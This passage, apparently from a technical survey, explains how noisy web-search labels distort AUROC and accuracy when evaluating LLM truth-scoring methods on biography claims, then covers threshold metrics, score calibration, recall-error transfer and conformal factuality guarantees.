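Pre-verification makes sense for grading a model's answers with fewer searches, but it is riskier for testing truth methods. Many truth methods rely on a language model's confidence, and if the labels do too, the test partly compares one measure of confidence with another. A popular misconception could get a high truth value and a "supported" label for the same reason, and without a search the mistake would go unnoticed. The risk is greatest if the same model writes the answer and labels the claims.

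Longer evidence can also make a rater less accurate. Niwa and colleagues tested six language models as raters, and the models scored lower when they had to find the relevant passage in a longer source or across several sources. The gap between the best and worst models tripled when they had to choose the right source themselves instead of reading a passage already selected for them. A full page is more likely to contain the answer, but the rater is also more likely to miss it. FaStfact compromises by selecting passages, which fails if a page words the fact very differently from the claim.

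### How well do the labels match people's verdicts?

SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts, and it was right in 76% of a sample of the disagreements. These figures leave its overall accuracy uncertain, though they are sometimes taken to show that it is more reliable than people. If the sample is typical, SAFE was wrong in 24% of the disagreements, or about 7% of all the facts. Its accuracy would then be 93% if every label it shared with the crowd workers was correct, but about 86% if one in ten of those labels was wrong. Song and colleagues also point out that this validation used only biographies, so it is weak evidence for other subjects.

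People don't always agree with each other either. Song and colleagues had all three of their judges assess the same 50 claims using the same search results. All three agreed on 82% of the claims, and two of the three agreed on another 14%. An automatic rater is unlikely to agree with people much more often than people agree with each other.

Wan and colleagues report higher agreement for FaStfact on a benchmark of 400 answers. Its labels matched the human ones exactly for 85.3% of claims, and for 92.9% after the verdicts were merged into supported, non-supported and irrelevant. Agreement was lowest for biographies, at 68.7% and 87.5%, so labels made this way may be less reliable for testing truth methods on FactScore-Bio, which consists of biographies.

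The same benchmark compares FaStfact with SAFE and VeriScore, using a variant of F1@K that also penalizes a system for counting too many supported claims. The score based on human annotation was 0.792. FaStfact came closest with 0.780, while VeriScore gave 0.899 and SAFE 0.960. SAFE's higher score doesn't show that it mislabels more claims, because the score also depends on how many claims a system extracts. SAFE and VeriScore both scored too high, but they should have scored too low if short snippets mainly caused true claims to go unsupported. The comparison may also favour FaStfact, since the annotators seem to have started from its list of claims. Wan and colleagues report how many of those claims the annotators removed, added, revised or kept unchanged, and most were unchanged.

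Niwa and colleagues checked their human labels by having two more people judge 50 of the claims. All three labels matched for 94% of them. The additional judges received the passage that the original annotators had used, so the check shows that people read the same evidence in the same way, but not that they would have found the same evidence. Careful labels also cost about $7.50 per claim. At that price, labeling the 1,764 claims from Llama-3-8B's biographies would cost more than $13,000, which helps explain why researchers use a language model and a search engine instead.

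All six language models were less accurate as raters on claims that directly answered the question, which matter most to a reader, than on supplementary ones. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so overall accuracy mostly reflects the supplementary claims and overstates how reliable the automatic labels are on direct answers.

A label can also depend on when the search is run. The answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so Niwa and colleagues gave every label a reference date. SAFE labels have no such date unless the researcher records one. Two research groups could run SAFE on the same answer a few years apart and get different labels for a claim such as the one about Shue's marriage.

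The choice of rater and evidence can also affect results more than the differences a researcher wants to measure. In Amatya and colleagues' experiments, switching the evidence source or the language model that judged the claims changed the results more than any of the five training methods did. The experiments evaluated the models that wrote the claims rather than truth methods, but the labels come from the same kind of procedure. Wrong labels could blur or distort the narrow gaps between truth methods on Llama-3-8B's biographies.

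## What do wrong labels do to the metrics?

Labeling claims by web search marks some true claims "unsupported" and some false ones "supported", but metrics are computed as if every label were correct. The resulting error depends on how many labels are wrong and which claims they belong to. This is easiest to see in AUROC, the chance that a supported claim gets a higher score than an unsupported one. Below, "true AUROC" means the value that perfect labels would give.

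### Errors unrelated to the truth value

Suppose that a true claim with a high truth value is as likely to get a wrong label as a true claim with a low one, and that the same holds among false claims. A rater that misreads search results at random would make errors of this kind. Let *a* be the share of claims labelled supported that are actually false, and *b* the share of claims labelled unsupported that are actually true. Then

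observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

To derive this, draw one claim with each label. The pair can be of four kinds, where A is the true AUROC:

| Claim labelled supported | Claim labelled unsupported | Share of pairs | Chance that the claim labelled supported scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| false | true | ab | 1 − A |
| true | true | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
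| false | false | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |

If both claims are true or both are false, only the labels differ, so the truth method can do no better than guessing. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives (1 − a − b)A + (a + b)/2. Subtracting 0.5 gives the formula.

Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80, 5% of the claims labeled "supported" are false (*a* = 0.05), and 40% of the claims labeled "unsupported" are true (*b* = 0.40). These rates are illustrative, not measured, but *b* is larger because raters also answer "unsupported" when the search finds nothing useful. If each pair has one claim with each label, both labels are right in 57% of pairs and both are wrong in 2%. In the other 41%, the claims are either both true or both false, so the predicted ranking matches the labels half the time by chance. The observed AUROC is 0.57 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.665.

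*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula. The rates *a* and *b* describe the labels and are the same for every truth method, so the distance between each method's expected AUROC and 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. The expected order of the methods therefore stays the same as long as a + b is less than 1. The derivation in the paper's appendix shows that the expected AUROC moves towards 0.5, although the main text calls AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in this case.

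Wrong labels shrink the measured difference between two methods, which makes it harder to detect. With the same error rates, methods with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.76 would have measured AUROCs of 0.665 and 0.643, so the gap falls from 0.04 to 0.022. Random sampling error doesn't shrink with the gap, so a researcher would need roughly three times as many claims to separate the two methods equally well.

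Noisy labels can also make a task look harder than it is, which may partly explain why semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.80 on quiz questions to 0.68 on biographies. If the quiz labels were perfect and the method worked equally well on both tasks, independent errors in the biography labels with *a* + *b* = 0.39 would explain the whole drop. A total that high is plausible, because *b* alone is 0.33 if 10% of all labels are wrong and every error falls among the 30% of claims labelled unsupported. Without measured error rates, we can't tell how much of the drop is real.

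The effect of wrong labels on AUROC also depends on the base rate. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) consider labels that each flip with the same probability p, and give the observed AUROC as A(1 − 2p) + p. Their formula matches the four-pair formula when half the claims are true, because *a* and *b* then both equal p. By their formula, a perfect method would score 0.90 with 10% of labels flipped.

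But suppose 90 of 100 claims are true. Flipping 10% of the labels mislabels 9 true claims as "unsupported" and leaves 9 false claims with that label, so *b* is 0.5. A perfect method would now score only 0.74. The same error rate does more harm here because so few claims are false that the mislabeled true ones make up half of the "unsupported" labels.

Accuracy, the share of claims for which a yes-or-no prediction matches the label, is less well protected. Take 1,000 claims, 600 of them labelled supported, with the same illustrative values of *a* and *b*. Of these claims, 730 are true and 270 are false. A perfect predictor would match only 81% of the labels. Two imperfect predictors can even change places:

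| Predictor | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every true claim, rejects 30% of false ones | 81.1% | 66.3% |
| Accepts 80% of true claims, rejects 80% of false ones | 80.0% | 68.6% |

Most of the wrong labels mark true claims as unsupported. The stricter predictor mistakenly rejects some of those claims, and the wrong labels make these rejections count as correct. This changes the predictors' ranking even though the label errors are unrelated to the truth values within each class.

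### Errors related to the truth value

In the ten-claim example, AUROC is 0.79. Suppose the rater wrongly marks one of the six supported claims as unsupported. If each is equally likely to get the wrong label, the expected AUROC is 0.73, as the formula predicts with a = 0 and b = 0.2. However, AUROC is 0.60 if the mislabeled claim is A1, which has the highest score, and 0.88 if it is B2, the supported claim with the lowest score.

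B2 is also the likeliest of the six to get the wrong label, because it is about an obscure person. That one error makes the truth method look better than it is. It can also put a worse method ahead of a better one. Imagine a rival that gives the same scores except for B2, which it raises from 0.50 to 0.87:

| Method | AUROC with correct labels | AUROC with B2 marked unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.88 |
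| Rival | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The rival is better because it recognises that B2 is true, and the wrong label penalises it for exactly that.

Santilli and colleagues formally analyse label errors that are correlated with a method's confidence scores. A method's measured AUROC is too high if its confident answers are more likely than its doubtful ones to be wrongly marked correct, and too low if they are less likely. The size of this distortion varies between methods, so their ranking can change, and a larger test set doesn't remove the distortion. They trace the correlation to some feature of the question or answer that both causes labelling errors and affects the method's score.

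*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) calculates how far wrong labels can move AUROC in the worst case. If a test set has equal numbers of correct and incorrect items, wrong labels on 5% of them can move AUROC by up to 0.10, however good or bad the method is. That is more than the gap of 0.062 between the best and worst of the 15 truth methods tested on Llama-3-8B's biographies.

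### The effect of answer length

Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods on short answers that four models gave to questions from four datasets. They kept the answers and scores fixed and changed only the procedure that marked the answers correct or incorrect. This changed both the AUROC values and the ranking of the methods.

Much of the error came from answer length. One common labelling procedure, ROUGE-L F1, compares the words in an answer with those in the reference answer and penalises extra words. For the question of how many symphonies Sibelius composed, the reference answer is "seven". The reply "Seven symphonies" gets 0.67, while "Jean Sibelius composed seven symphonies" gets 0.33. Both replies are right, but with the usual cut-off of 0.5, the procedure marks the full sentence wrong.

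Some truth methods also penalise length. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, and since each is below 1, longer answers tend to get lower scores. It therefore gives low scores to many of the long answers that ROUGE-L wrongly marks incorrect, which raises its AUROC. Answer length alone, used as a truth method, competed with the real methods when the labels were based on word overlap, but came last when a language model judged the answers.

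To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.80 to 0.85 between the language-model judge and the people, and 0.83 to 0.86 between pairs of people. ROUGE-L F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 had a kappa of zero, because full-sentence answers so rarely reach the cut-off that nearly all of them get the same label.

A truth method trained on biased labels can learn the bias. Santilli and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations, once with ROUGE-L labels and once with labels from the language-model judge. The scores had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.7 with answer length when the classifier was trained on ROUGE-L labels, and none when it was trained on the judge's labels. SAPLMA also learns from labelled answers, so it could pick up such errors too.

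Researchers can, deliberately or not, choose a labelling procedure that favours a particular method. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each method ranked among the top three across combinations of model and question set. One method, which scores an answer by its least probable word, ranked in the top three 12.5% of the time when they averaged over several language-model judges, and 50% of the time when they picked whichever labelling procedure suited it best.

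Length probably matters less for claims, which are all short, and SAFE labels them with a language model instead of counting shared words. But Santilli and colleagues stress that anything that influences both a model's confidence and the correctness labels can distort the results. They suggest rare words as a less obvious example, because unfamiliar wording can make a model less certain and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

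### Where web labels and truth values can share errors

Obscure subjects can cause a similar problem with web labels, because the search may miss evidence for a true claim that the model is also unsure about. A method that mostly measures how familiar the subject is would then look better than it should. Wikipedia pages limit the problem in FactScore-Bio, but a short page may cover few of the claims in a long biography.

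When many websites repeat a misconception, a false claim with a high truth value can be labeled "supported". This is the opposite error, and it also inflates AUROC. These points extend Santilli and colleagues' argument, since their experiments used reference answers rather than web searches.

Scores and labels are also linked when one model does several jobs. In Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini was both a writer and the decomposer. It may also have been the rater, as it is in their example settings, but they don't name the rater that produced the published labels. In Bakman and colleagues' experiments, the model that wrote the biography also wrote the questions about its claims.

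If the same model rates the claims, it may rely on what it learned in training when the search snippets don't settle a claim, which is also a risk with FaStfact's pre-verification. The decomposer can also correct a mistake while rewording a sentence. The corrected claim would then get a high score and a "supported" label, and the test would miss the error in the original answer.

Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model both in the truth method and as the judge could inflate the results, but they expect the effect to be limited because judging errors are rare. That is more reassuring for a judge with a reference answer than for a rater with only a few search snippets.

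The published results don't show whether this happened with the biographies. Verbalized confidence had the highest AUROC on both sets, leading the next method by 0.036 on GPT-4o-mini's biographies and by only 0.003 on Llama-3-8B's. Shared errors could produce this pattern if GPT-4o-mini was the rater. But GPT-4o-mini may be better at rating itself, since verbalized confidence also worked better for it on TriviaQA, at 0.836 against 0.759 for Llama-3-8B.

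The circularity is most direct when the truth method and the labels both rely on web search. If the labels came from SAFE, a method that reran SAFE and returned the same verdicts would have a measured AUROC of 1.00, however many of those verdicts were wrong. On the 1,000 claims used above for accuracy, its true AUROC would be 0.83. A perfect method would have a measured AUROC of only 0.775 on those claims, because it would disagree with SAFE wherever SAFE was wrong.

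A real search-based method would use different queries and prompts, so the overlap would be smaller. TruthTorchLM includes one such method, GoogleSearchCheck, but its entries for biographies are blank in the results table, and Yaldiz and colleagues don't explain why. Its entries are also blank for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so the reason may be something other than circular labels. On TriviaQA, which also has reference answers, the method scored 0.672 for Llama-3-8B and 0.779 for GPT-4o-mini.

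### Checking a sample by hand

Santilli and colleagues recommend comparing a language-model judge with human verdicts before using it on a new task. For web labels, a researcher can have people check random samples of the claims labelled supported and those labelled unsupported. These samples give estimates of *a* and *b*, and the noise formula can then be run backwards:

estimated true AUROC = 0.5 + (observed AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − a − b).

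Suppose people check 100 claims labeled supported and 100 labeled unsupported, and find that 5 of the supported ones are false and 40 of the unsupported ones are true. An observed AUROC of 0.665 would then correspond to a true AUROC of 0.80, but sampling error in the two error rates alone leaves a range of about 0.75 to 0.87. Checking these 200 claims would cost $1,500 at $7.50 each, the price of Niwa and colleagues' careful labels.

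This correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the truth values, and the same sample can help test this. Among the claims that people judge true, the researcher can compare the scores of those the rater labelled correctly with the scores of those it mislabelled. If the mislabelled claims score much lower, the correction will give the wrong answer. Computing AUROC from the human labels alone is then safer, with the claims weighted so that the sample reflects the whole test set. The people labelling the sample also need to find their own evidence, because the rater's snippets would lead them to some of the same mistakes.

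### Changing the rater

Using a rater from a different model family than the writer reduces the risk of shared beliefs. Ielanskyi and colleagues go further by using several judges with different prompts. They compute each method's AUROC with each judge's labels and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC estimate could reach 0.04, which is as large as many of the gaps between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

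Averaging labels can't remove errors that all the raters make. If every rater receives the same empty search results for a true claim about an obscure person, they may all mark it unsupported. Adding raters would make the result more stable without making it more accurate. Changing the search engine or giving the raters full pages would help more.

### Using tasks with answers that can be computed

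Another way to avoid wrong labels is to choose tasks where a program can check the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with automatic tests and writing tasks with exact constraints. On the writing tasks, most language-model judges did not produce the same ranking of the methods as the exact check. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced rankings that correlated with it.

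Amit and colleagues apply the idea to long answers with a benchmark called SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target). A program generates each problem together with its only correct answer. The main analysis covers six tasks:

- multiplying matrices;
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another;
- predicting the output of a Python function;
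- working out which logical variables are true or false;
- replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its complement;
- listing all the words of one category, such as animals, in the order they appear in a passage.

The model puts its final answer between markers, and a program splits the answer into small items, such as matrix entries, or into lines, such as matrix rows. An item is correct only if it exactly matches the item in the same position in the known answer. No language model extracts or judges the claims. The six tasks provide more than 50,000 items. On average, models got 37.8% of the items right in the DNA task and 68.0% in the Python task.

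Exact matching still involves a choice about what counts as an error. If a model leaves the first animal out of a list, every later animal moves up one place and may be marked wrong, even though it appears in the passage. The model may be rightly confident of those words, which would lower its measured AUROC. Amit and colleagues also tried aligning the two lists before comparing them, which counted more items as correct, especially in the logic task. For the main results, they compared items strictly by position because a correct value in the wrong place is often a real mistake, as in a matrix.

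In tests of more than 50 models, confidence scores separated correct from incorrect lines much better than correct from incorrect items. Within a single answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for items, so some did no better than guessing. Noisy labels can't explain such low values, although strict positions may contribute in some tasks.

Reasoning made models more accurate but worse at ranking their own answers. Asking a model to reason step by step lowered the median AUROC by about 2%, using a version trained to reason lowered it by about 5%, and doing both lowered it by 11.6%. A more accurate model's ranking can therefore be less useful for finding its remaining errors.

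SALT also let Amit and colleagues change earlier parts of an answer without changing the correct continuation. In the DNA task, they replaced correct items with wrong ones, or wrong items with correct ones, and had the model continue from there. Earlier errors made later ones more likely, and introducing errors lowered later accuracy more than fixing errors raised it. The share of correct items in the whole answer so far had roughly twice the effect of the share in the last ten items.

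The most relevant comparison for choosing a truth method is between scores computed from word probabilities and scores the model writes out, called verbalized confidence. On SALT, the probability-based scores were significantly better at ranking. On biographies with SAFE labels, verbalized confidence came first for both models. Biased labels could have caused this difference, but so could differences between the tasks. In SALT, the probabilities are for the exact text the model wrote, whereas a decomposer had reworded the biography claims.

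SALT's results carry over unevenly even to other tasks with known answers. Amit and colleagues compared the rankings of the probability-based scores on SALT and two existing benchmarks. At the level of lines, the AUROC rankings had a correlation of 0.68 with those on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Agreement with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, was weak. Their study also left out methods that sample several answers, such as semantic entropy, and methods that read a model's internal activations. To find out whether verbalized confidence is best for biographies, someone would have to check a sample of the biography claims by hand and compare the methods again.

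## What do accuracy, precision, recall and F1 measure?

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all compare yes-or-no predictions with labels, but a truth method produces scores. A researcher therefore has to choose a *threshold* first. The method accepts claims that score at or above the threshold, predicting that they are true, and rejects the rest. Each claim then has one of four outcomes, and a table that counts them is a *confusion matrix*. This is the matrix for the ten-claim example with a threshold of 0.5:

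| | Labelled supported | Labelled unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6 true positives (TP) | 2 false positives (FP) |
| Rejected | 0 false negatives (FN) | 2 true negatives (TN) |

The false positives are A3 and B1. The basic metrics are different ratios of these counts:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all predictions that match the labels;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted claims that are supported;
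- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of supported claims that the method accepts;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would, so a method with perfect precision but very poor recall still gets a low F1.

The next table gives results on the same ten claims for two thresholds and for a baseline that accepts every claim. The last two columns are explained below.

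| Rule | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at 0.5 or above | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Accept at 0.9 or above | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Accept every claim | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves only A1 and A2 accepted. Both are true, so precision is 100%, but the method now rejects four true claims. A reader who wants a few reliable facts might prefer 0.9, while one who wants to keep more of the biography would prefer 0.5.

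The last row shows a weakness of F1. Accepting every claim takes no skill, yet it scores 0.75, while the careful rule scores 0.50. F1 doesn't count true negatives, so a method gets no direct credit for rejecting false claims. Accuracy does count true negatives, but both rules have the same accuracy here because each gets six claims right.

### The positive class

So far, supported claims have been the positive class. A researcher who wants to detect hallucinations may instead treat false claims as the positive class, as Bakman and colleagues do. This changes precision, recall and F1 even though the predictions stay the same.

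With a threshold of 0.5, the method rejects only B3 and B4. Both are false, so its precision at finding false claims is 1.00. It misses the other two false claims, A3 and B1, so its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.67. If true claims are the positive class instead, the same predictions have a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.86. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher names the positive class. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation are the same whichever class is positive.

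### Balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation

*Balanced accuracy* gives the two classes equal weight, however many claims each contains:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)].

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a method accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A method that accepts every claim scores 1 on the supported claims and 0 on the unsupported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as random guessing.

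*Matthews correlation* (often MCC, for Matthews correlation coefficient) is the correlation between predictions and labels when both are written as zeros and ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1, when every prediction is wrong, to 1, when every prediction is right, and is 0 when predictions are unrelated to the labels. If a method accepts everything, the formula gives 0/0, which researchers usually count as 0. In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) describe MCC as high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. They added MCC and balanced accuracy because precision and recall hadn't clearly shown the gap between their detector and the language models they compared it with.

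Methods with the same balanced accuracy can still make very different errors. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five programs that judge whether a document supports a claim, using a benchmark of human-labelled claims divided into 14 datasets. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. The smaller Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had the same balanced accuracy with the two rates nearly reversed, so it accepted fewer unsupported claims but rejected more supported ones. Godbole and Jia recommend reporting both rates because some errors matter more to some users than to others.

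### How to choose a threshold

The simplest choice is a fixed 0.5. Godbole and Jia use it for their main comparison, following the benchmark's convention. It makes sense if the scores are real probabilities and the two kinds of error are equally bad. Otherwise, a researcher needs labelled claims, called a calibration set, and a rule for what the threshold should achieve. Different rules choose different thresholds, as the ten claims show when we use them as a calibration set:

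| Rule | Threshold | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1, supported claims positive | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Catch at least 75% of false claims | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest cost, if accepting a false claim costs five times as much as rejecting a true one | 0.90 | 0 | 4 |

The third rule sets a target recall with false claims as the positive class. It suits a user who must catch a certain share of the errors and will accept the resulting false alarms. Catching all four false claims would require a threshold above 0.88, the score of false claim A3, and that threshold would also flag four true claims.

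The last rule adds up the penalties for both kinds of error. A threshold of 0.90 gives a total of 4, one for each rejected true claim, while 0.70 gives 5 + 1 = 6 and 0.50 gives 10. If the scores are well-calibrated probabilities, the best threshold can be calculated without a search. When the penalty for accepting a false claim is *c* times the penalty for rejecting a true one, accepting claims whose probability of being true is at least *c* / (1 + *c*) minimizes the expected penalty. This threshold is 0.5 when the penalties are equal and 0.83 when *c* is 5.

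The threshold shouldn't be chosen on the same claims used to report the result. A researcher who tries every threshold and reports the best result is partly fitting chance patterns in the test set. This tuning would make even a useless method look respectable. On these ten claims, random scores would reach a best F1 of at least 0.75, because one of the thresholds tried would be low enough to accept every claim.

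Splitting the example shows how a threshold can perform on claims that weren't used to choose it. On Answer A alone, a threshold of 0.70 gives the best F1, 0.91. On Answer B, the same threshold rejects all four claims, including the true one, so F1 is 0. Tuning the threshold on B's own labels gives an F1 of 0.67. Some of this gap comes from fitting the threshold to so few claims, and some from the difference between the well-known person in A and the obscure one in B. More calibration data would reduce the first problem but not the second.

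### Putting scores on a common scale

Whether 0.5 is a sensible threshold depends on what the scores mean. Suppose we halve every truth value in the ten-claim example. The order of the claims doesn't change, so the method separates true claims from false ones just as well as before. But no claim reaches 0.5 now, so the method rejects them all and its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 also rejects every claim when a method averages log-probabilities, because those scores are never above 0.

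Yaldiz and colleagues mainly report metrics that don't need a threshold, because accuracy requires a separate threshold for each method. They warn that this can bias a comparison or make it unstable. Their library does offer ways to convert scores, including min-max scaling and isotonic regression.

*Min-max scaling* stretches the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

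The lowest and highest scores come from the calibration set, which doesn't have to be labeled for this step. In the ten-claim example, these scores are 0.30 and 0.95, so B2's 0.50 becomes 0.31 and A3's 0.88 becomes 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 on the new scale corresponds to 0.625 on the old one, so the method now rejects B1 and B2.

The rescaled scores are not probabilities, even though they lie between 0 and 1. B4 gets exactly 0 and A1 exactly 1 only because they have the lowest and highest scores. A single extreme score can also push all the others close together. If log-probability scores range from −1.5 to −0.2, a score of −1.5 is rescaled to 0, but adding one claim at −20 changes that to 0.93.

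*Isotonic regression* uses labels. It finds the function that never decreases as the score rises and that best fits the labels, with supported claims counted as 1 and unsupported claims as 0. In practice, an algorithm goes through the claims from the lowest score to the highest. Whenever a higher-scoring group has a smaller share of supported claims than the group below it, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their average. For the ten claims, the result is:

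| Original truth value | Claims | Calibrated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.40 | B4, B3 | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | B2, B1 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 to 0.88 | A6, A5, A4, A3 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | A2, A1 | 1.00 |

A3 is false but scores higher than three true claims, so all four end up in one group with a value of 0.75, because three of the four are supported. This value means that about three-quarters of claims with such scores should be true. The cost rule also works directly on these values. With a threshold of 0.83, it accepts A1 and A2, the same two claims that the search chose.

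Ten claims are far too few for isotonic regression. Two true claims scoring above 0.90 are not enough evidence that every future claim in that range will be true. Isotonic regression also can't correct a bad ordering, because it never places A3 below a claim that originally scored lower. It also creates ties, which discard some of the original order.

Bakman and colleagues encountered the scale problem when they combined all 19 of their methods into one score. They evaluated it with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), a ranking measure that is 0 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. With Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the best single method had a PRR of 0.78. Taking the highest of the 19 raw scores for each answer gave only 0.09, presumably because the highest score usually came from a method that produces large numbers. They then used 100 calibration samples to put the methods on a common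 scale. Subtracting each method's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which needs no labels, raised the combined score's PRR to 0.76, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.77.

### Does a threshold carry over to new data?

A user sets a threshold on one set of answers and then applies it to others. Bakman and colleagues tested how well this works for the same 19 methods. They treated wrong answers as the positive class, so recall was the share of wrong answers that a method flagged.

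They chose a threshold to reach a target recall on 500 calibration answers, then measured the recall it actually achieved on 1,000 test answers. They repeated this for targets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. The *Average Recall Error* (ARE) is the average gap:

ARE = average of |target recall − achieved recall| over all targets.

An ARE of 0.10 means the achieved recall missed its target by an average of 10 percentage points, whether above or below. The worst possible value is 0.5, which occurs when the thresholds flag everything or nothing, regardless of the target.

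These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B tested on TriviaQA. NaturalQA contains real questions that people typed into Google.

| Method | Calibrated on TriviaQA | Calibrated on NaturalQA | Calibrated on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

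MARS averages the log-probabilities of the words in an answer, giving more weight to words that matter for the question. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

The values near 0.035 are about as low as this test allows, because sampling error alone would produce an ARE of about 0.03 if a third of the answers were wrong. Semantic entropy and P(True) are therefore equally good when the calibration and test questions come from the same source. With a threshold set on GSM8K's mathematics problems, semantic entropy is still usable, but P(True) misses its target by 25 points on average.

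This can happen even if P(True) ranks answers well on both tasks. The threshold that catches 80% of wrong mathematics answers depends on how high those answers score. If wrong quiz answers tend to score higher than wrong mathematics answers, fewer of them fall below the threshold, although they may still score lower than the right quiz answers.

Verbalized confidence does badly even when the task stays the same, probably because models tend to give round numbers such as 90 or 95. This produces so few distinct scores that many recall targets fall between two possible thresholds. A method can therefore rank claims best, as verbalized confidence did on biographies, and still be awkward to use with a threshold. Averaging verbalized confidence over several questions per claim would give more distinct values.

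Bakman and colleagues conclude that only MARS, semantic entropy and Eccentricity, which measures how far apart several sampled answers are, had consistently low errors. They say every other method's error exceeded 0.10 in at least one setting, but in their own table a variant of Eccentricity peaked at 0.098.

The results for GPT-4o-mini are less clear. For 10 of the 16 methods that could be used with it, thresholds set on NaturalQA worked better on TriviaQA than thresholds set on TriviaQA itself. This may be because GPT-4o-mini gets fewer questions wrong on TriviaQA than on NaturalQA. Only wrong answers help to set a recall threshold, so a harder set of questions can give a steadier estimate, even if its questions differ slightly from those in the test set.

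### Tests on claims

These results all cover short answers. For claims from long answers, Bakman and colleagues report only PRR, so we don't know the ARE of any method on biographies. A threshold set on quiz questions could easily fail there, because the methods must also rely on generated questions and on claims worded by another model.

The experiment by Godbole and Jia is a partial substitute. They used Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B to score statements that six language models had written from source documents. They set a threshold using one model's statements and applied it to the other five. Instead of recall, they compared each model's predicted error rate, the share of its statements that the checker rejected, with the rate according to human labels. The table gives the average gap in percentage points:

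| Source material | Fixed 0.5 | Threshold set to match the error rate | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Web passages (MARCO) | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Yelp business data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

A threshold can therefore carry over fairly well from one writer to another if the researcher chose it for the purpose at hand. Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimated error rates worse on all four sources. When false statements are rare, balanced accuracy gives each one a lot of weight. If 5% of statements are false, catching one more false statement raises balanced accuracy as much as 19 false alarms lower it, so the best threshold for balanced accuracy may reject many more statements than are false.

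This test changes the writer but not the task, and the checker can read the source document. We can learn little from it about how well a confidence-based method would work when moved from quiz questions to biographies.

### Guaranteeing a whole answer

The rules above choose a threshold by counting claims, but a reader may care more about whether the answer contains any mistakes. Many answers can contain a mistake even when precision is high. If each accepted claim had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, a biography with 25 accepted claims would be free of errors only 28% of the time.

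Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the threshold with whole answers in mind. Their method deletes the claims that score too low and merges the remaining ones into a shorter answer. The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set limits for new cases. It works as follows:

1. Collect *n* questions, have the model answer them, and label every claim in the answers.
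2. For each answer, find the lowest safe cut-off, meaning that every claim above it is true. This is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim. In Answer A it is 0.88, the score of A3, and in Answer B it is 0.60, the score of B1.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, such as 0.2 for a target of 80%.
4. Sort the *n* cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold for new answers.

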